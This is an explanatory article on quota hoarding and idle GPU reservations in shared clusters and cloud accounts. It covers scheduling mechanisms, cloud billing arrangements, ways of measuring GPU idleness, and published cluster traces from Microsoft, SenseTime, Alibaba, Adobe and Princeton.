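# Quota hoarding and idle reservations in shared GPU clusters and cloud accounts

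## How GPUs are shared out in clusters and cloud accounts

Quota hoarding is holding more of a shared computing resource than the holder would keep if it bore the burden this puts on everyone else. The resource here is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations in parallel. GPUs now do most of the work of training and running AI models. They are expensive, so companies and universities tend to buy or rent them in bulk and divide them among many teams. A team has an idle reservation when GPUs it holds do no work for some stated period, say an hour. An idle reservation can be hoarding or a sensible precaution, and telling which takes some knowledge of how a GPU gets from the shared pool to one person's program.

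The pool is usually a cluster, which is a set of computers (nodes) connected by a fast network and managed as a unit by one piece of software, the scheduler. Users submit jobs to the scheduler rather than choosing a node and starting a program on it themselves. A job is a program together with a request for hardware to run it on. SchedMD's *Overview* of Slurm, an open-source scheduler, defines jobs as "allocations of resources assigned to a user for a specified amount of time". The scheduler grants jobs access to nodes, starts and monitors the work there, and queues the jobs that cannot start yet.

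A hypothetical company has a cluster of 100 GPUs, four to a node, shared by a language team, a vision team and a robotics team. Each team is a tenant, meaning a team, project or customer that shares the cluster with others. Each tenant has a quota, which is the most GPUs it may hold at one time. The language team's quota is 48, the vision team's is 32 and the robotics team's is 20.

These quotas add up to exactly 100, so each team is guaranteed its full quota as well as limited to it. Any GPUs a team leaves unused within its quota sit idle unless the operator lends them out. The company could instead set the ceilings at 64, 48 and 20, a total of 132, on the assumption that the teams will rarely all be busy at once. Fewer GPUs would sit idle, but a team well within its quota might find none free.

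A reservation is narrower than a quota because it sets aside specific capacity for one holder, whether or not the holder uses it. OpenPAI's *How to Set Up Virtual Clusters*, a guide to an open-source platform for AI jobs, illustrates the difference. An administrator with three machines can give one team two of them without specifying which two, or can "pin" a named machine to the team for debugging and quick tests. If the robotics team has one of its five nodes pinned, the four GPUs on that node are reserved for the team at all hours.

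### Why a job gets a whole GPU

Most clusters allocate GPUs in whole numbers. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on clusters, does this by default. Under the rules in Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, a user cannot request half a GPU, and two containers (packaged programs) cannot share a GPU, even if they are unlikely to need it at the same time. A job that needs a tenth of a GPU's power therefore keeps the rest from everyone else.

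There are ways around this, but they have drawbacks. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* describes a setting that makes one physical GPU appear to the scheduler as several, with programs taking turns on it. Their memory is not isolated, and a fault in one program can affect the others. Requesting two slices does not double a program's computing power, because the GPU divides its time equally among all the processes running on it. Some newer NVIDIA chips have a different mode, Multi-Instance GPU, which divides the chip into fixed smaller parts and isolates memory and faults in hardware. None of this matters much for large training jobs, because they fill many whole GPUs.

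### The path of a request

Suppose a researcher on the vision team submits a job and requests 16 GPUs for 24 hours. Both numbers are the researcher's own estimates.

The scheduling system first checks the new 16-GPU job against the team's quota of 32. If the team already holds 12 GPUs, the job would bring it to 28, so the job passes. If the team holds 20, the job would bring it to 36, so it has to wait even if every robotics GPU is empty. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, runs this check with Kueue, a Kubernetes add-on. Kueue intercepts each job and determines whether it may start. The ordinary Kubernetes scheduler then looks for nodes for the jobs that Kueue admits.

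A job goes into a queue if it fails the quota check or too few GPUs are free. Waiting jobs hold no GPUs, so queueing doesn't waste hardware by itself. But it gives teams a reason to avoid the queue, because a team that gives up its GPUs today may have to wait to get them back tomorrow.

After a job passes the quota check, the scheduler must place it on machines with free GPUs of the right type, and the quota records can be wrong about what is available. Kafonek and Dorsey report that jobs at Runway sometimes passed the quota check and then waited because no node could take them. The configured quotas may have drifted above the real number of machines, or a system program may have been occupying GPUs that Kueue did not count. A job waiting this way uses up its team's quota without computing anything. Runway now blocks any configuration change that would set quotas above the number of GPUs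 in the cluster.

Once the job starts, its 16 GPUs stay allocated to it until it ends. Capacity can sit idle longest at this stage. A researcher may open an interactive session, test something for twenty minutes and go home with the session still running. A job may spend an hour preparing data on CPUs while its GPUs sit idle. The scheduler's allocation record looks the same in these cases as it does for a job using its GPUs fully, so actual GPU use has to be measured separately.

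A job releases its GPUs when it finishes, someone cancels it or it reaches a time limit. These limits vary widely. SchedMD's sample Slurm configuration caps debugging jobs at 30 minutes and sets no limit for batch jobs. Under Kueue, cutting a team's quota is a slow way to get GPUs back, because Kueue generally lets running jobs continue and applies the lower quota to later submissions. If the GPUs belong to a reservation, they return only to the reservation's holder when a job ends. The pinned robotics node goes back to the robotics team even if that team has nothing to run.

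### Priority and preemption

When several jobs are waiting, the scheduler uses their priorities to decide which goes first. Slurm assigns a priority when a user submits a job and can raise it as the job waits, so that low-priority jobs eventually run. Priority alone only moves a job up the queue, so if all 100 GPUs are busy, even the highest-priority job must wait for another job to finish.

Preemption removes that wait by stopping a running job so that another can have its resources. Say the company has chosen the looser ceilings, the cluster is full, and the language team needs 16 GPUs for a service that customers depend on. The scheduler then stops less important work. At Runway, Kueue stops the lowest-priority jobs first and, among jobs of equal priority, those that have been running for the shortest time. A stopped job loses any work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the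 program's state. Kafonek and Dorsey therefore call tolerance of preemption "cultural", because users had to save their work often and accept that some jobs would stop without warning.

Preemption is also slow, because programs need time to shut down and stopping one job can set off further preemptions. Runway sees gaps of 20 to 30 minutes between the order to preempt and the start of the new job. For a 16-GPU job, that is up to eight GPU-hours in which the hardware may do little useful work for either job. A team running a live service therefore has some reason to keep a few spare GPUs of its own, even where the rules let it reclaim others.

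### Jobs that need many GPUs at once

Large training jobs split one model, or one stream of data, across many GPUs that exchange results at every step. If one GPU is missing, the others must wait. According to *KEP-4671*, a Kubernetes design proposal for handling such jobs, if the parts of a job don't start together, either expensive hardware sits idle or the program times out waiting for the missing parts and fails.

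In the worst case, two such jobs deadlock, each holding nodes the other needs, even though no one has behaved badly. Suppose 60 of the 100 GPUs are free, which is 15 nodes, and the language and vision teams each submit a job that needs 40 GPUs, or ten nodes. A scheduler that hands out nodes one at a time might give eight to the first job and seven to the second. Neither job can then start, and the 60 GPUs stand idle until somebody steps in.

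Gang scheduling solves this by giving a job all its GPUs together or none of them. One team's job then starts on 40 GPUs, the other waits, and 20 GPUs remain for smaller work. Add-ons to Kubernetes have done this for years, but the standard scheduler gained the feature only recently, and in stages. In the first version, which Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling* (2025) describes, the scheduler held places for some parts of a job for up to five minutes while it tried to place the rest, so capacity could sit unused. The version that Kubernetes (2026) presented in May considers all the parts as a group in one pass, and if the group does not fit, it places nothing and tries again later. In September, Kubernetes (2026) moved the feature to beta, one step short of general release. The scheduler can now also evict lower-priority work to make room for a whole group, and a group's owner can specify that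 an eviction must stop the entire group, since what remains of a training job is rarely worth keeping.

Gang scheduling prevents the deadlock, but large jobs still have to wait for enough GPUs. If a job needs 40 GPUs and 28 are free, the scheduler can give the 28 to small jobs, but then 40 may never be free at once. Or it can keep the 28 idle until 12 more are free. Slurm offers a compromise called backfill scheduling, which runs a short job on the idle GPUs if it should finish before the large job could start. How well backfill works depends on how accurately users declare their run times. In any cluster that runs large jobs, some GPUs are idle because the scheduler is holding them until a large enough block is free.

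### Renting GPUs from a cloud provider

Many organizations instead rent GPUs from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, inside virtual machines called instances. The same terms have different meanings in the cloud, and "quota" is the most likely to be misunderstood.

A provider's service quota limits what an account may create but doesn't reserve any machines. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* states, "Quotas don't guarantee that resources are always available." If our company had a quota of 100 GPUs in a region where the provider had run out, it would get none. The quota is meant to protect other customers from sudden surges in one account's use. It costs nothing to hold, so a large unused cloud quota is not idle capacity the way an unused quota in the company's own cluster can be.

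On-demand instances are the simplest way to get GPUs under a quota. The customer starts one if the provider has it, pays for the time it runs, and stops it at will. An idle instance is billed at the full rate. Stopping it ends the charge but releases the GPU, and the provider may have none left when the customer wants one again. For this reason, Google Cloud describes the supply of on-demand machines as "best-effort". It also sells spot instances, which it can preempt at any time, at up to 91% off. Google offers no ordinary on-demand quota for several of the newest chips, including NVIDIA's B200 and H200, only quotas for preemptible or committed use.

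With a capacity reservation, unlike a quota, the provider sets machines aside in a particular location, and the customer pays for them from that moment. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer who reserves 20 machines, runs 15, and is billed at the on-demand rate for both the 15 running instances and the 5 unused ones. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation*, which covers Azure, and Google Cloud's *About reservations* set out essentially the same terms. If our language team reserved 48 GPUs at an invented price of $3 per GPU per hour and used 36, the 12 idle ones would cost $864 a day.

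Reservations generally count against the quota as well. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, active but unused reservations count toward the account's limit, and Google deducts quota as soon as it creates a reservation. (A summary table in Google's guide to AI hardware lists standard reservations as using no quota, but its detailed pages on quotas and reservations both contradict this.) An account can therefore reach its limit through reserved machines that nobody is using.

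Ordinary reservations of this kind have no minimum term, and the customer can cancel at any time. However, AWS may charge for cancelling a reservation made for a future date. It also sells Capacity Blocks for machine learning, which customers must pay for in full when they book, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*. The customer then pays the same amount whether it uses the block, leaves it idle or gives it up early.

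A commitment is a contract to pay for capacity or spending over a fixed term, usually one or three years, in return for a lower price. AWS's *What are Savings Plans?* offers discounts of up to 72% on these terms. The customer owes the money whatever it runs: under AWS's *Reserved Instances billing*, the charge covers the entire term "regardless of actual use". The name "reserved instance" is unfortunate, because most such contracts reserve no machine. Microsoft's *Save costs with Azure Reserved VM Instances* warns that a customer with an approved quota and a paid-up commitment can still fail to get a machine. (AWS does sell one variety, tied to a single zone, that holds capacity too.)

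Customers often combine the two, using a reservation to secure the machines and a commitment to get a lower price. Suppose our company has committed to 30 GPUs, and the language team has reserved 48 and is running 36. Under Google's method, the company pays the discounted rate for 30 GPUs and the full rate for the other 18, 12 of which are idle.

| Arrangement | Does it hold GPUs? | Who pays when they stand idle |
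|---|---|---|
| Quota in the company's own cluster | Yes, if all quotas together fit in the cluster and nobody lends out the unused part | The company, which has already paid for the hardware; the team only if the company bills it internally |
| Cloud service quota | No | The provider, which owns any unsold machines |
| On-demand instance | While it runs | The customer until it stops the instance, then the provider |
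| Capacity reservation | Yes | The customer, until the reservation ends |
| Term commitment | Usually not | The customer, to the end of the term |

"The customer" in this table is a whole company, and the team that asked for the GPUs may never see the bill. Suppose a central platform group owns the reservation for 48 GPUs and shares it with the three teams. Both AWS and Google then charge each team's account for the machines it runs and, by default, charge the owner for the rest. The language team pays for its 36 GPUs and the platform group pays for the 12 idle ones, even if the platform group reserved 48 because of the language team's forecast. Since October 2024, AWS has let a company charge the unused part to any one of the accounts that share the reservation, including the language team's (*Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, 2024).

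## What it means for a GPU to be idle

The 12 idle GPUs in the last example were easy to count because no machine was running on them. Idle capacity is harder to see once a job holds a GPU. Operators measure use in at least six ways, and the same cluster can look almost full by one measure and three-quarters empty by another.

### GPUs that do no work

The loosest measure is allocation, the share of a cluster's GPUs that the operator has assigned to someone. By this measure, only unassigned GPUs are idle. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a cluster of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba and put its allocation at 93%, or 68% without the low-priority jobs that fill gaps. Alibaba bills its departments for what they request, so allocation directly affects its revenue. But a GPU that a team has reserved and forgotten counts the same as one training a model at full speed.

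A stricter measure also counts a GPU as idle if the job holding it never uses it. Some of these jobs never needed a GPU, and others never got going. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) looked for the second kind in a trace (a log of jobs and their resource use) from the same Alibaba cluster. Of about 40 million execution records, 52.70% never became ready, meaning that the software never finished downloading and starting up. This percentage counts a record of a few minutes as much as one of several days, so it doesn't mean Alibaba wasted half its GPU time. In the paper's modeling sample, the median declared duration was 25 minutes and the mean was over five hours.

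A job can also use its GPU for a while and then stop using it. To define when that GPU is idle, an operator has to choose an activity threshold and how long the GPU must stay below it, and these choices vary widely. In *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a node counts as idle after 30 minutes below 5% utilization. Under its *User Notification and Enforcement* policy, which began in August 2025, the University of Virginia sends a warning after about three hours if a job has never used its GPU, and after about five idle hours if it has.

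At the other extreme, *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) counts a GPU with a program loaded as idle if, for at least five seconds, its computing and memory activity stays below 5% and its data traffic stays below one gigabyte per second. The data cover 756 GPUs on an academic cluster, recorded every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the time, had one loaded but were idle for 15%, and were active for 61%.

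The reserved GPUs were therefore idle for 39% of the time, but it would be a mistake to call all of that hoarding. Some jobs began by downloading a large model or preparing data, before any program reached the GPU. Once a program was loaded, most of the gaps were short. The median was 9 seconds, and 99% were under 14 minutes. Nearly half followed heavy data transfer between the GPU and the rest of its computer, which suggests that programs were waiting for data. At Runway, handing GPUs from one job to another takes 20 to 30 minutes, so nearly all of these gaps would close before anyone else could use them. (The rare long gaps do matter more than their number suggests, since one of 14 minutes holds as much time as 90 or so of the median length.)

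The measured idle share depends on the cutoff. GPUs were idle for 19% of the time they had a program loaded under the five-second rule, 24% under a one-second rule, and 16% under a ten-second rule. The type of work matters even more. GPUs serving live requests were idle for 61% of that time, because requests arrive in bursts and the model has to stay loaded between them. For training, the share was about an eighth.

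### GPUs that are running a program

People commonly check whether a GPU is busy by reading the "GPU utilization" figure in nvidia-smi, a command-line tool from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines this figure as the percentage of the last sample period (at most one second) during which at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a piece of a program that runs on the GPU. The figure measures only time, so a kernel that uses a tiny part of the chip counts as much as one that fills it.

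*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) shows that nvidia-smi can greatly overstate the share of a GPU in use. A GPU contains many processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, and NVIDIA's A100 has 108 of them. The researchers ran an endless loop that did no useful work on an A100 for 20 seconds at a time, varying how many SMs it occupied. A job on a single SM can register as 100% utilization while the other 107 are idle.

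SM activity corrects for this. NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide defines it as the fraction of time an SM has at least one group of threads active, averaged over all SMs. A loop on one SM of an A100 scores just under 1%. A score of 20% can mean that a job uses a fifth of the SMs all the time or all of them a fifth of the time. Threads waiting for data from memory also count as active, so a high score doesn't prove that the GPU is computing. NVIDIA considers a score of 80% or more necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and a score below 50% a likely sign of ineffective use.

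Many real jobs fall far below that. In the Alibaba cluster that was 93% allocated, the median SM utilization for models serving live requests was 6%.

SM activity should be the stricter measure, so it should never exceed the nvidia-smi figure for the same GPU. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that it sometimes does. They attribute this to clock speed, which varies as a GPU runs and affects the number of cycles that the SM measure counts. A small difference between the two figures may therefore not be meaningful.

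Model FLOPs utilization is stricter still. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and the measure compares the useful operations a job gets through with the most the chip could perform. For a language model, which processes text in small pieces called tokens, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the formula as:

model FLOPs utilization = (tokens per second × operations required per token) ÷ peak operations per second

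Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses. A model that uses 10 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token. NVIDIA's B300 chip can perform up to 2,250 trillion operations per second, enough for 37,500 tokens. If it actually processes 7,875 tokens per second, its model FLOPs utilization is 21%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% as the steady figure for pretraining a model on B300s, but slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18%.

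Low figures like this are common even when every GPU is in use. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) describe a review of several of the company's large clusters. Training jobs averaged about 20%, against a healthy range of 35% to 50%, and only about a fifth of the workloads reported the measure. Two jobs had problems that taking GPUs away would not have fixed. In one, a robotics job on 256 GPUs, someone had left a debugging setting on, and the GPUs spent most of each training step waiting for extra checks to finish. Removing the setting made the job 2.5 times as efficient by the team's hardware measure. The other job's reported figure was 54% because its software had overcounted the operations, and the corrected figure was 18%.

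### One cluster, several correct figures

The three teams at the hypothetical company might reserve 90 of its 100 GPUs and run programs on 60 of them, with those 60 averaging 40% SM activity. The cluster would then be 90% allocated and 60% busy, but only 24% utilized, because 60 GPUs at 40% have as many SMs active as 24 GPUs at 100%. A third of the reserved GPUs, 30 of the 90, would be idle.

The 90% and the 24% are both correct, so a manager defending the hardware budget could quote the first and a company selling optimization software could quote the second. Either could also change the figures by counting only the reserved GPUs, which are 67% busy and 27% utilized. It is more useful to ask where the other 76 GPUs' worth of capacity is lost.

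| Missing capacity | Where it is | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GPUs | Unallocated | Jobs that fit on the free machines |
| 30 GPUs | Reserved, with nothing running | Lending the GPUs out or taking them back |
| 36 GPUs' worth | Inactive SMs in running jobs | Better code, faster data supply or several jobs per GPU |

Only the 30 GPUs in the middle row are idle reservations, and hoarding might explain all of them or none. If the company kept only 24 GPUs, as the 24% figure might suggest it could, it would have to stop most of its running jobs unless several of them could share a GPU.

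### The Princeton cluster

Sheinberg and colleagues measured a cluster at Princeton University in enough detail to separate some of these losses. They published the study in October 2026, using data from fall 2024. A monitoring program read the activity of each of the cluster's 319 A100 GPUs every 100 milliseconds for several months. The researchers could confidently match jobs to particular GPUs only for the last ten days, so their analysis covers that period, in which 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs.

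The cluster's GPUs were lightly used, but jobs waited a long time to get them. Across all the GPUs, compute utilization averaged 29% and memory utilization averaged 16%. The median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days. Only 343 jobs used more than one GPU, so the two-day figure may not be typical of other periods. Single-GPU jobs made up 95% of the total. Half of them averaged under 5% SM activity, and only a tenth averaged more than 50%.

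The clearest cases of users holding GPUs they didn't need were jobs that never used their GPU. They made up about 18% of all jobs but only 2.82% of the reserved GPU-time. Most lasted less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that these were very small tasks or jobs whose owners had requested a GPU by mistake. About three-quarters of the time lost this way went to the few of these jobs that ran for more than eight hours, which were 0.6% of all jobs, or about 44.

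Enforcement may have kept the share low. Princeton University's *Job Defense Shield* can cancel jobs whose GPUs are at 0% utilization, and in a sample warning, Princeton threatens to cancel a job once its GPUs have gone unused for two hours. If the program was active on this cluster in fall 2024, it can't have covered every job, because those 44 passed eight hours.

The 2.82% is also a minimum for idle reservations. It excludes any interactive session that someone used briefly and then left open all day, because the session did use its GPU. The share of reserved time spent in long idle stretches must be between 2.82% and the much larger share that low SM activity might suggest.

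The long queues had other causes too. Each job received whole GPUs, even if it used little of their capacity. Users also predicted run times poorly. Only about 20% of requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual run time, and a substantial share were off by more than a factor of ten. About 34% of jobs ran until they reached their time limit, though some of those were interactive sessions or jobs that save their work and continue later.

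These errors make it harder to backfill gaps with short jobs. A user who asks for 24 hours and needs two may wait longer for a suitable slot, and the scheduler plans around 22 hours of work that won't happen. But the GPU goes back to the pool as soon as the job ends, so a padded time request doesn't create an idle reservation. It can delay jobs in the queue, but utilization figures don't isolate that effect.

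Some of the idle time was part of how the jobs worked. For 12 hours, one job on 16 GPUs, which the researchers think was training an AI model, repeatedly pushed its network connection to the limit. Its GPUs stopped for about one second in every seven, apparently to wait for each other. Sheinberg and colleagues see such pauses as a chance to run a second job on the same GPUs. But the first job still needs all 16, so its owner could not have given any back.

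### Which measures bear on hoarding

The best evidence of hoarding is a reserved GPU that sits idle long enough for someone else to have used it. The clearest case is a GPU that is idle for an entire job, followed by one that is idle for hours in the middle of a job. Waiting times also matter. If no one is waiting, 30 idle GPUs aren't currently delaying other teams, whereas at Princeton, releasing even a few idle GPUs might have shortened someone's two-day wait.

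SM activity and model FLOPs utilization mainly measure how well a job uses the GPUs it has. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), which covers Google's AI chips (TPUs), splits a fleet's efficiency into three parts. Scheduling goodput measures how often a job has all the chips it needs to make progress. Runtime goodput falls when data loads slowly or a program saves its checkpoints inefficiently, and program goodput measures how well the code itself uses the chips. Only scheduling goodput concerns who holds the chips. A team with slow code may need every chip it has, and may need more than a team with fast code.

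A check for complete inactivity would miss some teams that hold more GPUs than they need. A team might spread a two-GPU job over eight GPUs, or run a pointless loop so that its GPUs look busy. Very low SM activity over several days is therefore a good reason to ask a team what it is running, but it isn't enough to tell whether the team is hoarding.

Headline utilization figures often don't separate idle reservations from lightly used GPUs. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, reports average GPU utilization of 5% and blames a "hoarding instinct", but either or both could produce an average that low. At Alibaba, low utilization has more than one cause. According to Li and colleagues, departments reserve spare GPUs for traffic peaks and equipment failures. Large generative models also often fill a GPU's memory while leaving most of its processing units inactive. Alibaba can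 lend out the spare GPUs when traffic is low, but it can do little with the inactive processing units, because a GPU whose memory is full has no room for a second job.

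## What cluster traces show about reserved GPUs

Companies release job traces from their clusters mainly so that researchers can test new schedulers on realistic work. Nearly every trace therefore includes each job's size, start time and duration, but some give much more detail than others about what the GPUs were doing.

The logs from the five clusters below cover 2017 to 2024. The first four predate the boom in large language models, so they are better evidence of how people come to hold idle GPUs than of how much capacity is idle today.

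| Cluster | Period | Size | What the log has on GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Philly | October–December 2017 | 96,260 jobs, thousands of GPUs | Whether each GPU was running anything, averaged by the minute |
| SenseTime's Helios | April–September 2020 | 3.36 million jobs (about half of them on GPUs), 6,416 GPUs | Which GPUs had a job, from the scheduler's records |
| Alibaba's PAI | July–August 2020 | 1.2 million tasks, 6,742 GPUs | Share of SMs in use, every 15 seconds |
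| Adobe's Sensei | January–October 2021 | 545,467 training runs, 2,826 machines | Whether reserved GPUs were in use, every 15 seconds |
| An Alibaba cluster | October 2024 | 10,365 GPUs | Requests, waiting times and allocation |

### Unused quotas next to long queues

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, divided the four Helios clusters into 105 "virtual clusters" and gave each one to a single group. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* that every machine belonged to exactly one virtual cluster, the quotas could not add up to more than the hardware, and the scheduler never preempted a job. SenseTime could resize a virtual cluster as a group's needs changed, but a group with a full queue could not temporarily borrow another group's empty machines.

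On average, 65% to 90% of the GPUs had a job on them, depending on the cluster and the hour of the day, so 10% to 35% had none. Hu and colleagues call this measure "utilization", though it is closer to what other operators call allocation. In May 2020, among the ten largest virtual clusters within one of the four clusters, two were more than 90% busy most of the time, while another two mostly stayed below 65%. The busy ones typically had much longer queues.

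In another of the clusters, three users, about 1% of the total, accounted for over 70% of all queueing time. None of them was among the ten heaviest users.

The Helios trace is good evidence that fixed quotas can leave GPUs idle while other people wait, and *DeepShare* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a 219-GPU university cluster. Helios is weak evidence of hoarding, because SenseTime's rules kept machines in a group's virtual cluster whether or not the group wanted them. The trace also doesn't show when a job held a GPU without using it.

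*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 75 days of jobs from 14 virtual clusters in Microsoft's Philly cluster. Each virtual cluster had a quota, but the scheduler lent unused GPUs to any group with more work to run. Once 90% of Philly's GPUs were in use, the scheduler could preempt jobs to restore each group's share.

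Jobs on Philly still waited, but about 80% of the waiting time came from fragmentation rather than from groups using up their quotas. The free GPUs were too scattered to suit the waiting jobs. When two-thirds of the GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty, so a job that needed a whole server could wait while a third of the cluster was free. The two companies ran different jobs in different years, so comparing them isn't a fair test of lending. But Philly does show that a cluster can have idle GPUs and a long queue even when no one is hoarding GPUs.

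### Jobs that use little of what they hold

In the best-known figure from Philly, GPUs with a job on them were busy only 52% of the time on average. Jeon and colleagues call this an upper bound because their monitoring software, like nvidia-smi, did not measure how many of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors were working.

Some of the lost time came from how the scheduler placed jobs. Jobs on 16 GPUs averaged 40% utilization, but those spread over eight servers averaged 29% because their GPUs had to exchange results over a network they shared with other jobs. In a controlled test, the same two-GPU training job reached 58% on one server and 50% across two.

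The 52% average also combines brief pauses with long idle stretches. A job whose GPU pauses for half of every second averages 50% utilization, and so does a job that computes for 12 hours and then sits idle for 12.

A busy GPU can also be doing work of little value. Users at Philly chose in advance how many passes a training job would make through its data. Logs for about 2,500 jobs recorded the model's error during training, and roughly three-quarters of these jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest error in the first 40% of the passes. Among the jobs that finished successfully, an average of 62% of GPU time went on that last 0.1%. Some users may have needed the improvement, but others might have stopped much earlier if they had been paying for the GPUs. Utilization measures would not reveal such low-value use, because the GPUs were working throughout.

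Alibaba's 2020 trace seems at first to show extreme over-requesting. The company's Platform for Artificial Intelligence (PAI) let users request a fraction of a GPU. Weng, Xiao and colleagues found in *MLaaS in the Wild* that the median task instance (one running copy of part of a job) requested half a GPU and used 0.042 of one. They conclude that most users ask for more than they need.

But the twelvefold gap is a poor measure of how much more users requested than they needed. On PAI, a request for half a GPU guaranteed half its memory, while all the programs on the GPU shared its processing units as needed. A user who requested half a GPU may have needed all of that memory, which can't be determined from SM use. Memory needs vary widely. *Harvest* (2026), which collects results from several studies, reports that GPUs in one cluster that only served models used an average of 43% of their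 memory, while half the GPUs in a cluster for developing language models used more than 75%.

Weng and colleagues also attribute the low GPU use to a shortage of other resources, especially CPUs, rather than to a lack of work. Three ad-click prediction models they examined spent about 80% of their time fetching and preparing the next batch of data on CPUs, and about 10% on the GPU. About 18% of all task instances barely used a GPU because they did work, such as data preparation, that runs mostly on CPUs.

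Alibaba could recover much of this capacity without taking anything away from anyone by running several tasks on one GPU. Weng and colleagues simulated the same workload without sharing and found that sharing required half as many GPUs on average, and up to 73% fewer at the morning peak. Serious conflicts between tasks were rare. GPUs were at least 95% busy in only 7% of readings, and in a five-day sample, fewer than 5% of those busy GPUs were running more than one task.

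One large block of idle GPUs on PAI resulted from the operator's own scheduling policy, which reserved high-end machines for demanding tasks and packed everything else onto low-end ones. On average, only 49% of the GPUs in the high-end machines were allocated, compared with over 70% in the low-end machines. The policy cut the average wait by 68% for demanding tasks and by 45% for all tasks, so low allocation alone doesn't show that the reserved GPUs were wasted.

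### Notebook sessions at Adobe

The jobs on Philly, Helios and PAI mostly ran unattended from start to finish. Notebooks are interactive. A notebook is a document containing short blocks of code, called cells. The user runs a cell, looks at the result, edits the code and runs it again. A background process keeps the data and variables in memory between runs, so the user doesn't have to start over each time. Jupyter Notebook is the most widely used notebook software.

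Carver, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NotebookOS*, analyzed notebook sessions on Sensei, Adobe's AI platform. To open a session, a user specified a number of GPUs, and the platform attached them to that session until it closed. The full trace covers ten months of 2021, but the detailed figures come from June to August. (The paper's totals don't agree. Its 2,826 machines had eight GPUs each, which makes about 22,600 and fits the 166 million GPU-hours it reports, but it also mentions roughly 12,000 GPUs. The idle shares don't depend on which total is right.)

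Reserved GPUs were idle over 81% of the time. Nearly 70% of them were never used during the session that held them. About three-quarters of sessions used their GPUs for 5% of the time or less, and only a tenth used them for more than 31%. These figures measure idle reservations much more directly than anything from the older traces, because they compare how long a session held its GPUs with how long it used them.

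Notebooks hold GPUs between runs for understandable reasons. When a cell finishes, the session may still have a model and a data set in the GPU's memory, and giving up the GPU means saving them elsewhere and reloading them later. The next run also often comes within minutes. At Adobe, the median run lasted two minutes, and the median time from one run to the next was five. Some services send each notebook run to an ordinary job queue, but then the user has to wait for a place in the queue and for the software to start, which isn't worth it for a two-minute test. Closing a session is also a chore, and according to Carver and colleagues, many users leave their notebooks idling until the provider takes the resources back.

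Pauses for editing can't explain most of the idle time, though. A user who starts a two-minute run every five minutes keeps a GPU busy 40% of the time, and most sessions were far below that. If the GPUs that were never used were held for about as long as the others, they would account for roughly 70 of the 81 percentage points of idle time. Editing, lunch breaks, nights and everything else would account for only about 11. Most of the loss would then come from GPUs attached to sessions that didn't need them, or whose owners never got around to using them.

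That estimate would be too high if the unused sessions were mostly short. Readings every 15 seconds could also have missed very quick tests, so a few of the "unused" GPUs may have done a little work. Tests that short would hardly affect the 81%.

Sheinberg and colleagues found that jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.82% of reserved GPU-time at Princeton. The Adobe figure of nearly 70% isn't directly comparable because it counts GPUs rather than time, and Princeton may have been cancelling idle jobs. Still, the gap is so large that the way people get their GPUs probably matters a great deal. A Princeton job gave up its GPU when the program ended or reached its time limit, while an Adobe session kept its GPU until somebody closed it.

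Carver and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 such machines cost $18.3 million a month, even with discounts for long-term use. If their GPUs were idle 81% of the time, nearly $15 million of that went to unused GPU time. Adobe might not have been able to save that much, because a company that commits to machines for a fixed term pays for them whether or not it uses them. The trace also doesn't show that anyone else was waiting for the GPUs.

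NotebookOS, the system that Carver and colleagues built in response, assigns GPUs to a session only while a cell is running. It keeps three copies of each session, each on a different GPU server. When the user runs a cell, a copy on a server with enough free GPUs uses them to run the code and then releases them. The copies synchronize small items such as variables, while large ones such as a model's parameters go to shared storage in the background. If none of the three servers has enough free GPUs, the system can move a copy to another server or add more servers.

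NotebookOS saved more than 1,187 GPU-hours over 17.5 hours of real notebook work, equivalent to freeing about 68 GPUs for the whole period. It relies on users rarely running code at the same moment, so it would help less on a platform where most sessions were training at once. But the result suggests that people at Adobe held so many idle GPUs partly because the platform gave them no other way to keep a session ready.

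### How demand has changed since 2020

*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares requests on an Alibaba production cluster in October 2024 with requests from July 2020. In 2020, 80% of requests were for part of a GPU. By 2024, nearly all were for whole GPUs, and 70% were for all eight in a machine. Jobs also ran longer, with the longest 1% lasting at least 19.8 days in 2024, compared with less than a day in 2020. Packing small tasks onto one GPU, which saved so much on PAI, can save little on a cluster like this.

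Duan and colleagues say such long jobs lead to "GPU hoarding", but they mean only that the GPUs take longer to become available to others. A job that keeps eight GPUs busy for three weeks training a model isn't holding more than it needs.

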